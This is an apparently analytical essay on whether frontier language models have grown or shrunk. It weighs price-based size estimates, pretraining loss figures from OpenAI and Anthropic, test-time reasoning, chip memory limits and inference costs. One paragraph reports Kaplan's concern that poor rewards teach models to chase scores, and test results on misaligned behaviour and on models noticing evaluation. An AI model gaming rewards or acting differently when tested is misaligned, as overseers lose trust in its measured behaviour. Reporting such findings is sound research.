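| GPT-4 | $60 | Not given |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | up to 55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 |
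| GPT-4o | $10 | 100–150 |

Erdil compared them with an Epoch AI model of the cost of running GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on NVIDIA's H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour. To generate over 100 tokens a second at GPT-4o's price and still earn OpenAI a profit, a language model had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or 225 billion parameters. Erdil rounded this to 200 billion and thought the estimate could easily be off by a factor of 2.

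The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker, because a very well-optimised system might have been able to run even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's price and speed without losing money. Erdil's lower figure depends on the assumption that Anthropic charged well above cost and the observation that Sonnet hardly slowed down with 100,000 tokens of context. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow also estimates that the models of that period were 4 to 8 times smaller than GPT-4. This range almost exactly matches Erdil's two estimates, so it may not be independent evidence.

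Open-weight models are better evidence for the general trend, since anyone can count their parameters. Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 has 70 billion. Erdil found that both did better on benchmarks overall than the original GPT-4. Even if GPT-4 was only half as large as people think, Llama 3.3 would still be less than a tenth of its size.

Erdil gave several reasons for the change:

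- Demand for AI jumped after ChatGPT, and running the models became a large part of their cost. Developers responded by training smaller models on more text. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, used far more training computation than Llama 2 70B but was the same size.
- Developers had moved from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law to the Chinchilla rule, which recommends fewer parameters for a given training budget.
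- Distillation was improving small models. Erdil thought that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both probably learned from larger ones.
- Developers were starting to spend computation on generating training text, which makes training more expensive without adding parameters.
- Models were starting to reason at length. A chatbot that answers immediately only has to keep up with its reader, but one that writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token it shows has to be much faster.

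The last reason connects the two hypotheses, because longer reasoning gave developers a motive to shrink their models. They wanted to reduce cost and waiting time, and a larger model might still have reasoned better. Erdil expected larger models to do better as the budget for each answer grew. He thought a small model might lose coherence over long texts or miss complicated patterns that hard problems depend on.

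Developers were also holding back from very large training runs until they had better methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on the need to be sure "you've algorithmically got the right thing" before spending heavily on one run. The article gives xAI's Grok 4 as an example of what can go wrong. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but assessments did not put it clearly ahead of GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which the article describes as smaller. Some people suspected that xAI lacked improvements the other labs had found.

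### The return to larger models

In April 2026, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* described Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI base model called "Spud" as a new, larger class of model. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described "big model smell", the impression that users have to explain less to a larger model to get what they want. Neither company gave a parameter count. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model. That would be consistent with a model about five times as large, but price also depends on demand and on how much profit the developer wants.

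The table puts the main figures together. They are for total parameters, and their reliability varies a lot.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | OpenAI's own figure |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Unconfirmed claim |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | Erdil's estimate from price and speed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | Erdil's guess from price and speed |
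| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | Open weights |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | Open weights |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | about 1 trillion | Open weights |
| Largest open-weight model in Bojie Li's tests | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Open weights |
| Largest closed models in Li's tests | 2026 | about 1.5 trillion | Estimate from knowledge of obscure facts |
| Mythos and Spud | 2026 | Unknown | Descriptions as "larger" |

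The estimate for the largest closed models is Li's, as corrected by Benjamin and Lawrence. It could be off by a factor of three in either direction, which gives a range of 500 billion to 4.5 trillion parameters. The largest closed models could therefore be no larger than the biggest open ones, or more than twice GPT-4's reputed size.

Open-weight models have certainly grown in total parameters, but they now use fewer for each token. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for each token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion and Kimi K2 uses 32 billion. From Llama 3.1 to Kimi K2, total size grew by a factor of about 2.5 while computation per token fell by more than 90%. The best open models have therefore reached or come close to trillions of total parameters, but they have been moving away from that range in active parameters.

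### OpenAI's loss figures

A model's size only partly determines how good its base model is. Pretraining loss is a more direct measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki on 22 November 2026, gives this loss for the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures it on its own program code. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI staff explaining that the code makes a very good test because they know it isn't public, so a model can't have memorised it.

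*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives exact values for several of the later models. The last column of the table below converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
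| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Pachocki thinks these small changes account for most of what is new in each generation. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 could use a chain of thought productively, which led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics that OpenAI had been giving its models for over a year. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

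If he is right about GPT-4, longer reasoning only helps once the base model is good enough. This would set a minimum model size, but that minimum could fall below its 2023 level, because better training can bring a smaller model to the same loss.

The thresholds are also much easier to identify in hindsight than to predict. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. thezvi adds that loss fell and mathematics improved while everything else was improving too, so the lower loss may not have caused the better mathematics.

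From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, pretraining loss hardly changed, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. OpenAI's models still improved enormously, and thezvi concludes that nearly all of the improvement came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. This is some of the best evidence that a lab can make large gains without a better base model.

Then the loss began to fall faster. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models, leaving out the unreleased one. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, it would have taken more than six years to get from o3's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's. According to 机器之心, METR estimated the acceleration at roughly 4 to 10 times and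 found no comparable acceleration in benchmark scores.

OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to AI doing the research, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. *gw's Shortform* (gw 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. When it fixed the problem with Spud in around March 2026, the gains from two years of ordinary research appeared all at once, and OpenAI could use the computing power that had built up to train a few larger models in quick succession. gw presents this as a baseline that other explanations have to improve on, not as established fact.

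If gw is right, part of the fall in 2026 comes from larger models, and the pace should slow once OpenAI has caught up. But gw doesn't say how much of the fall came from size rather than from the two years of research.

### How much of the fall could come from size

Better text and training methods also lower loss, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a larger model. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of how much size could contribute. For a dense model with 200 billion parameters (Erdil's figure for GPT-4o) trained on 15 trillion tokens (as Llama 3 was), the size term is about 0.056 and the data term about 0.031.

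Unlimited parameters would therefore lower the loss by 0.056, and unlimited text would lower it by another 0.031. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.172, from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.732 for the unreleased model. By this calculation, size alone can explain at most a third of the fall, and size and text together about half.

The formula was not designed for this use. Its constants come from general text and 2022 training methods, and its terms could be larger or smaller for OpenAI's code. Still, they would have to differ greatly for size to be the whole explanation. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic holds the same view, according to 机器之心, and says that better algorithms have come to dominate the growth in capability.

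Toby Ord, the philosopher who proposed the rule for converting test-time computation into pretraining, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of the measurement. The test consists of code, and developers now emphasise code more in training. If a developer doubled the share of code in its training text, the model's loss on code would fall even if the model were no larger and no better at anything else. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. thezvi thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

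Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of open-weight base models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all of which appeared after the models had finished training. The three losses correlated strongly, so a model with a lower loss on code usually had a lower loss on other text too. His results hardly depended on which loss he used. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, but it can't rule it out for OpenAI, whose training data nobody outside the company can examine.

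The earlier part of the curve may also be less flat than it appears. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict. If tokens became 5% longer on average and the model predicted each character exactly as well as before, its loss per token would rise by 5%, from 0.91 to about 0.96. A real improvement of that size would then look like no change.

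Comparisons between companies are harder still, since each has its own tokenizer and test set. Microsoft is an exception because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and has access to OpenAI's test set. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, about the same as that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For other companies, he suggests measuring loss per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

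### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but pointed out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

To show how much this matters, he compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The figures here are as 机器之心 reports them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses come from different tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

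| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's strongest internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

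GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The obvious explanation is that they share the same or a very similar base model, and that o1 gained from reinforcement learning and from reasoning before it answers. If so, the number of parameters hardly changed. Epoch AI's public index gives o1 142.7, almost the same as Anthropic's version of the index, and o3 147.1, slightly lower than Anthropic's version, so the pattern doesn't depend on which version is used.

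GPT-4.5, which was larger than GPT-4, is the most interesting test of the size hypothesis. OpenAI staff quoted by Lockwood described each whole number in the GPT series as a 100-fold step, presumably in training computation, so half a step would be a factor of 10. Like GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 answers without a long chain of thought, but it scores 10 points higher. A better base model therefore helped a good deal, though reasoning helped more, since o3 reached 149 with a worse base model than GPT-4.5's.

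This doesn't show that OpenAI wasted its effort on GPT-4.5's size, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4.5 would have scored with o3's training and thinking time. The closest comparison may be GPT-5.5, a later model that thezvi says has a similar loss, but OpenAI had also improved its reinforcement learning by then.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern over a shorter range. The loss of Claude Sonnet stayed at 0.279 through three versions while its score rose by 10.5 points, mostly with version 3.7, the first that could reason at length. But the jump of over 29 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5 came with a large fall in loss. In 2026 Anthropic seems to have improved both its base models and its later training. Even so, the gains in score were not proportional to the falls in loss. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points over Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, and Fable 5.2 gained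 another 4.8 points as the loss fell by a further 0.011.

The scores come from Anthropic's tests, which ran Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the configurations available to the public. This difference could matter a lot for comparing Claude with o1 or GPT-4o, but it matters little for comparing those two with each other.

### What Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about

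The two men were arguing about safety policy. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not pass them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses he sees in using loss. One is that a chain of thought greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. He also pointed out that nobody knows the lowest loss models can reach. As they approach it, he expects loss to fall more slowly while each small fall brings a larger gain in intelligence. Gwern made a similar argument in 2020.

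Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining loss would stop the wrong models. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. A developer could also raise its measured loss without making its products worse, for example by changing the end of the training schedule. And a developer that couldn't improve its base models would probably take a smaller, cheaper one and apply far more reinforcement learning.

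Kaplan considers that outcome dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores. In Anthropic's automated tests, misaligned behaviour fell as model size increased, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. He expects that a laboratory barred from better pretraining could keep making progress on a small base model.

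The policy dispute rests on a question about where a model's abilities come from. Pachocki describes everything after pretraining as eliciting abilities that the base model already has. On that view, GPT-4o's base model already had most of o3's abilities, and later training only brought them out. Yue and colleagues' experiments on small models support this view, but Qu's suggest that reinforcement learning can also build abilities from a few early successes. The loss figures fit both views, since neither predicts that reinforcement learning changes the base model's loss.

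### How much computation Claude models took to train

On the day of Kaplan's post, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases much less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* adds that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so their models may well have taken more compute.

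By the 6ND rule, 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a dense model of about 830 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. A dense model with 5 trillion parameters would need 6 × 10^26 FLOP for the same text, six times the limit. So if these models trained on roughly that much text, very few of them can have used trillions of parameters per token.

A mixture-of-experts model with 5 trillion total parameters and 250 billion active ones could train on 50 trillion tokens for 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still under the limit. McCandlish's statement is therefore compatible with Claude models that store anywhere from a few hundred billion to several trillion parameters in total.

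The 10^26 FLOP figure is stronger evidence against the brain-based estimates. Cotra's lowest median for a brain-sized model was 10^31 FLOP, 100,000 times as much. Kaplan goes further and thinks a developer may eventually be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it doesn't limit the pace of its research. He adds that computing power would still be perhaps the most important resource, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

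### Progress at a fixed loss

Kaplan chose a handful of models as examples to make a point. Ivanov, a researcher at Aether, looked for the same effect in every open-weight reasoning model for which he could find both a base model and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't fit on his machine. This left 19 models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026.

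His method had three steps:

1. He measured the loss of each base model and adjusted it so that differences between tokenizers didn't matter.
2. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.
3. He read off the effect of the date. For a given loss, models gained 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0.

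The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same era. Ivanov estimates that open models with equally good base models improved about half as fast, at 6.9 points a year (52% of that rate, with an interval of 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether the same holds for closed models, but if it does, a limit on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

This gives the weak test-time claim some support, but models with the same loss can differ in size. For example, a base model from 2025 might need 200 billion parameters to reach a certain loss, while one from 2026 needs only 100 billion because its training text was better. The formula treats the two as equal. A 200-billion-parameter model from 2026 would have a lower loss than either, and presumably a higher score. If base models have improved in this way, models of a fixed size have been gaining more than 6.9 points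 a year, and 52% understates how much progress developers could make without adding parameters.

Other factors could push the estimate in the opposite direction. If developers increasingly train on material that resembles the benchmarks, scores will rise over time without a matching rise in general ability. Open models may also have learned from the outputs of larger closed models, in which case some of their progress depended on the larger models' parameters. And 19 models is a small sample for separating two effects that both change over time. When Ivanov used only one laboratory's models, the result changed noticeably, although 52% stayed within the margin of error.

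### Why the effects are hard to separate

Ivanov's formula uses release date as a single variable for everything that improved after pretraining. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 also combines different causes, though fewer of them, because o1 had more reinforcement learning and wrote far more tokens per answer. The effects of these two changes are hard to separate even in principle, because much of what a model learns from reinforcement learning is how to use a long chain of thought.

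The 15.5 points are therefore a poor measure of how much longer thinking can substitute for size. They combine the gains from a new kind of training and from more computation per answer, so a developer that already has the training and only lets its model think for longer should expect a smaller gain.

The base models with the lowest losses in 2026 probably had more parameters, better text and better methods than their predecessors, and their developers then gave them more reinforcement learning. When such a model starts proving theorems, any of these changes could be responsible, so the effect of size is hard to isolate. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from better methods. A plot of loss against parameters would be more useful for testing the two hypotheses.

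A proper test would start with several base models that differ only in size. A developer would give each the same reinforcement learning, then measure all of them at several lengths of thinking, both on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically and on tasks whose answers can't. Researchers have done parts of this with models of up to a few tens of billions of parameters. Running the test on models with trillions of parameters would be expensive, and a company that had the results would have commercial reasons not to publish them.

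## What memory, speed and price allow

A larger model may be more capable, but if it writes only a few tokens per second, or costs more than the worker it would replace, it is hard to sell and slow to improve by reinforcement learning. A laboratory could still run a few copies for its own use, so these limits don't determine how large an AGI can be, but they strongly affect what developers will build first.

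### Generating one token

AI chips keep a model's parameters in fast memory next to the processor and read them again for every pass through the network. According to NVIDIA, one of its current Rubin chips has 288 GB of this memory and can read it at 19.2 TB per second. If the chip runs a dense model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, reading them takes 5.2 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 190 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token takes only about 0.01 milliseconds, so the processor is idle nearly all the time.

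Developers avoid this waste by batching, or handling many users' requests together. The chip reads the parameters once and uses them to produce the next token for every request. In this example, about 450 requests could share each reading before the arithmetic took as long as the reading. Each user would still get nearly the same speed, at a small fraction of the cost. Real systems fall short of this because the chip must also read the attention data it has saved for each request.

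A mixture-of-experts model needs less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same size, but just as much memory. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to *Kimi K3*, a page by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Each token therefore takes about a 27th of the arithmetic that a dense model of the same size would need. SemiAnalysis reports that the model routes each token to 16 of its 896 experts and stores each parameter in 4 bits. All 2.8 trillion parameters, or 1.4 TB, must stay in memory because the next token could need any of the experts.

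In a large batch, different tokens are routed to different experts. If the routing were even and independent, 256 tokens would use 99% of the experts, so a busy system reads nearly the whole model on every pass. The total number of parameters then determines how much the system has to store and read, and the number active for each token determines how much it has to calculate.

Developers are still finding ways to add stored parameters with little extra computation. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in a lookup memory. The model uses only 16 billion parameters for each token it writes.

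### Nesov's argument about linked memory

Kimi K3 doesn't fit on one chip, so several chips must each hold part of it and exchange results many times per token, which takes very fast links. NVIDIA's older servers link 8 chips this way, and its newer racks link 72. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, argues in *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* that the memory of these linked groups has limited how many total parameters a model can have and still run at a useful speed.

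His calculation goes as follows:

1. Half of the memory holds parameters and half holds users' attention data. At 4 bits per parameter, a group with 1 TB of memory can hold 1 trillion parameters.
2. A larger model can be split across several groups, but each token has to pass through them in turn, which takes longer.
3. The target is 80 tokens per second. Nesov assumes that the system drafts several tokens at a time and accepts three per pass on average, so a pass can take 37.5 milliseconds.
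4. If a group takes T milliseconds to read all its memory, a pass through N groups takes (N + 1) × T/2. Each group spends T/2 on parameters. Reading the attention data adds another T/2 in total, because only 1/N of the requests are at any one group at a time. N can therefore be at most 75/T − 1.

A GB200 rack takes 24 milliseconds to read its memory, so N is at most 2, and two racks of 14 TB can hold about 27 trillion parameters. The same calculation gives these caps:

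| Linked group | Year | Memory | Time to read it | Groups in a row | Cap on total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 2023 | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 2024 | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 2025 | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 2026 | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 2027 | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |
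| Rubin Ultra "Kyber" rack | 2028 | 110 TB | 12–13 ms | 4 | 442 trillion |

The years are when Nesov expects companies to have installed enough of each system, usually a year after its release.

Nesov's memory figures mostly agree with the published specifications. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* gives 192 GB per GB200 chip, or 13.8 TB for 72 chips, and NVIDIA lists 20.7 TB for the Rubin rack. The Rubin rack's bandwidth is less certain. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) puts it at 2.74 times that of the GB300 rack, which matches Nesov's figure, but NVIDIA now lists 1,400 TB per second, about 12% less. At that speed, reading the rack's whole memory takes about 15 milliseconds. Four racks are still just within the limit, so the cap of 83 trillion parameters still holds.

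Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* reports 1 TB of memory per chip package and 144 packages per rack, which makes 144 TB per rack instead of Nesov's 110. If the bandwidth is the same, the larger memory takes longer to read and only three racks fit the limit, so the cap hardly changes.

The date may change more. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra slips to 2028* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis report that these racks won't ship until 2028. NVIDIA replied only that its roadmap was intact. If the report is right, Nesov's cap for 2028 would probably apply from 2029.

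The caps also depend on which chips a developer has. According to figures in *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), OpenAI probably still relied mostly on servers with 0.64 to 1.44 TB of memory in late 2025, while Anthropic had Amazon racks with 6 TB. A group of 256 Google Ironwood chips has 49 TB.

Nesov's argument may also explain why models shrank after GPT-4. He estimates that the best use of a 2024 training budget would have been a model with 4.2 trillion total parameters, three times as many as the servers could run at the target speed. But models can exceed these limits. GPT-4's rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters are above the 2023 cap, and Nesov thinks this is because speed mattered less before models reasoned at length. DeepSeek also spread the experts of DeepSeek-V3 across several linked groups, though Nesov doubts that this would work well for the largest models.

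Developers also may not have built anything as large as a cap allows. Nesov expects them to come fairly close when they have enough training computation, because extra total parameters cost little until the memory runs out. He estimates 10 trillion total parameters for 2026, assuming a training run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. McCandlish says most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which makes that assumption doubtful for those models. Nesov's rule gives about 3 trillion at 10^26 FLOP. He also estimates 240 trillion for 2028 and 1,400 trillion for 2031, assuming that training budgets keep growing very quickly.

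### What longer thinking costs

A model can read a prompt's tokens together but has to write its answer one token at a time, which is partly why output costs more than input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

Time is often a bigger constraint than cost. Based on the trade-offs between model size and tokens generated that have been measured so far, a model with 100 billion parameters might have to write between 10 million and 100 billion tokens to match one with 10 trillion parameters. At 100 tokens per second, a single chain of 10 million tokens takes 28 hours, and one of 100 billion takes 32 years. At $10 per million tokens, the shorter chain would cost $100 and the longer one $1 million.

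Long chains of reasoning also take up memory that could serve other users. If each token of context needed 100 kilobytes of attention data, half the memory of a Rubin rack could hold about 1,000 requests of 100,000 tokens, but only about 100 requests of a million tokens. The cost of each reading of the model's weights would then be split among a tenth as many users. Reading the attention data also creates the memory traffic that removed much of the small models' advantage in Sadhukhan and colleagues' study. Newer designs reduce this traffic. About three-quarters of Kimi K3's layers use a form of attention that keeps a fixed-size summary instead of data for every earlier token.

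Saving the attention data is still much cheaper than calculating it again. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text that Fable 5.2 has already processed and saved. If an agent returned to the same 100,000 tokens 80 times, those reads would cost $1.60 at that rate, compared with $64 at the full input price.

Separate attempts can run side by side, so ten attempts can take about as long as one, but they cost about ten times as much because the model still has to write every token. Developers can also charge more for faster output, which they can produce by, for example, putting fewer requests in each batch. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* lists a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in two versions with the same benchmark score. The standard version takes 38.6 minutes and costs $3.68 per task. The fast version costs 20% more, at $4.42, and takes less than half as long, at 16.3 minutes.

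Writing tokens is only part of the wait when a model uses tools. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 took 56.4 minutes per task on a test of office work, writing 120,000 tokens over 83 turns. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives the model's speed as 62 tokens per second. At that speed, writing the tokens would take 32 minutes.

### A smaller model that writes ten times as much

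DeepSeek's two V4 models allow a fairly direct comparison because the company publishes their sizes:

- V4 Flash has 284 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, and writes 122.7 tokens per second, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.
- V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, and writes 78.1 tokens per second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*.

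In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave their prices as $0.28 and $3.48 per million output tokens. Suppose V4 Pro solves a problem with 10,000 tokens and V4 Flash needs 100,000. Leaving out the prompt, the costs are:

| | Tokens written | Price | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | 10,000 | 3.5 cents | 2.1 minutes |
| V4 Flash, one chain | 100,000 | 2.8 cents | 13.6 minutes |
| V4 Flash, ten attempts at once | 10 × 10,000 | 2.8 cents | 1.4 minutes |

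The smaller model can write 12 times as many tokens as the larger one for the same money, but only 1.6 times as many in the same time. It is therefore a good substitute on problems that suit parallel attempts, but a poor one when a user is waiting for a single long chain of reasoning.

The smaller model's price advantage could easily disappear. DeepSeek has raised its prices since April. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists the cheapest host for the newer and larger V4.1 Flash at $0.42 per million output tokens, or 4.2 cents for 100,000. The April prices also weren't proportional to model size. V4 Pro cost 12 times as much per token as V4 Flash, but it has only 3.8 times as many active parameters and 5.6 times as many in total. If prices had been proportional to active parameters, the smaller model's answer, which used ten times as many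 tokens, would have cost 2.7 times as much as the larger model's.

The factor of ten is also only an assumption. After further training in July, with no change to its design, V4 Flash overtook the existing V4 Pro on independent tests. Larger models don't necessarily save many tokens either. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than K2.6, a model with 1 trillion parameters, but K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, compared with $4 for K2.6.

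### Reinforcement learning and heavy use

Cheap, fast generation also matters during reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate every attempt it learns from. DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated 5.3 million answers in training. At 10,000 tokens each, those answers would cost about $15,000 at V4 Flash's April price and $184,000 at V4 Pro's.

Writing the answers would also take 10 days at V4 Flash's speed and 15 days at V4 Pro's if each of the 10,400 training steps had to wait for its answers. With 100,000 tokens per answer, it would take 98 days at Flash's speed and 154 at Pro's. Developers can shorten this by letting the model write new answers while it trains on earlier ones, but then it learns from answers that a slightly older version wrote.

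GPT-4.5 may have had this problem. Nesov guesses that it had about 7 trillion total parameters. He calculates that it would have needed five of the eight-chip servers available at the time and could have generated at most 44 tokens per second. OpenAI never released a version that reasoned at length, even after better racks became available, so slow hardware can't be the only reason.

Heavy use also makes extra training worthwhile, since a developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. Epoch AI describes this with a simple formula, in which T is the computation used for training and I is the computation used to run the model:

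output ∝ I × T^c

Earlier estimates put c at around 1, which means that ten times more training computation cuts the computation needed to run the model on the same work by a factor of ten. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and expects to use 10^28 FLOP running it. Training with 10^27 FLOP instead would reduce the running computation to 10^27 FLOP and the total by a factor of about five. With c = 1, the total is lowest when training and running use equal amounts. Epoch AI warns that this trade-off holds only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

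Extra training compute can go into a larger model or into more text for a smaller one. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, training a dense model with 500 billion parameters to match one with 1 trillion takes an extra 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The smaller model then uses 10^12 fewer FLOP per token, so the saving exceeds the extra training compute after 45 trillion tokens. If 100 million users each generated 10,000 tokens a day, that would take 45 days.

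### A 100-trillion-parameter model and Erdil's forecasts

In his December 2024 article for Epoch AI, Erdil also considered a model about 50 times as large as GPT-4, with around 100 trillion parameters. He thought the hardware of the time could run it at 10 to 20 tokens per second, for about $3,000 per million output tokens. An hour of continuous output would therefore cost $108 to $216.

The model would have to be extremely useful to justify this. Erdil noted that even without long reasoning, it would cost nearly as much as hiring a person. He guessed that most customers would get more from a model with 1 to 10 trillion parameters and more test-time computation, but he called this speculation and gave it little weight.

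OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a price of $50 per million output tokens. At late-2026 prices, $3,000 would buy 60 million output tokens from Astra or 75 million from Claude Fable 5.2. If a 100-trillion-parameter model cost $3,000 per million output tokens, it would have to be good enough to make up for writing 60 to 75 times less for the same money.

Better hardware should narrow this gap. NVIDIA projects that its Rubin racks will run one existing model at a tenth of the cost per token of GB200 racks. Nesov estimates that a model with 240 trillion total parameters, 7.9 trillion of them active, could sell for $165 per million output tokens in 2028, about one-eighteenth of Erdil's figure for a smaller model. He bases this price on a guess about the size of Anthropic's Mythos 5, so it could easily be far off, but it suggests that Erdil's objection applies mainly to 2024 hardware.

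Erdil ended with two forecasts. In one, he gave about an 80% chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. That date has passed, but outsiders can't check the forecast properly because the companies haven't published the sizes of GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude 4. The open-weight models of 2025 count slightly against it, since Kimi K2 was smaller than GPT-4's rumoured size.

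Erdil also gave about a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after those releases. This forecast can't be checked until 2028, and then only for models with published sizes. Among open-weight models, Kimi K3 is 2.8 times as large as Kimi K2, which was released about a year earlier. Three years of growth at that rate would make models about 22 times larger, well beyond Erdil's limit, though a single step is poor evidence of a trend. Nesov's estimates imply even faster growth, from about 7 trillion total parameters in 2025 to 240 trillion in 2028.
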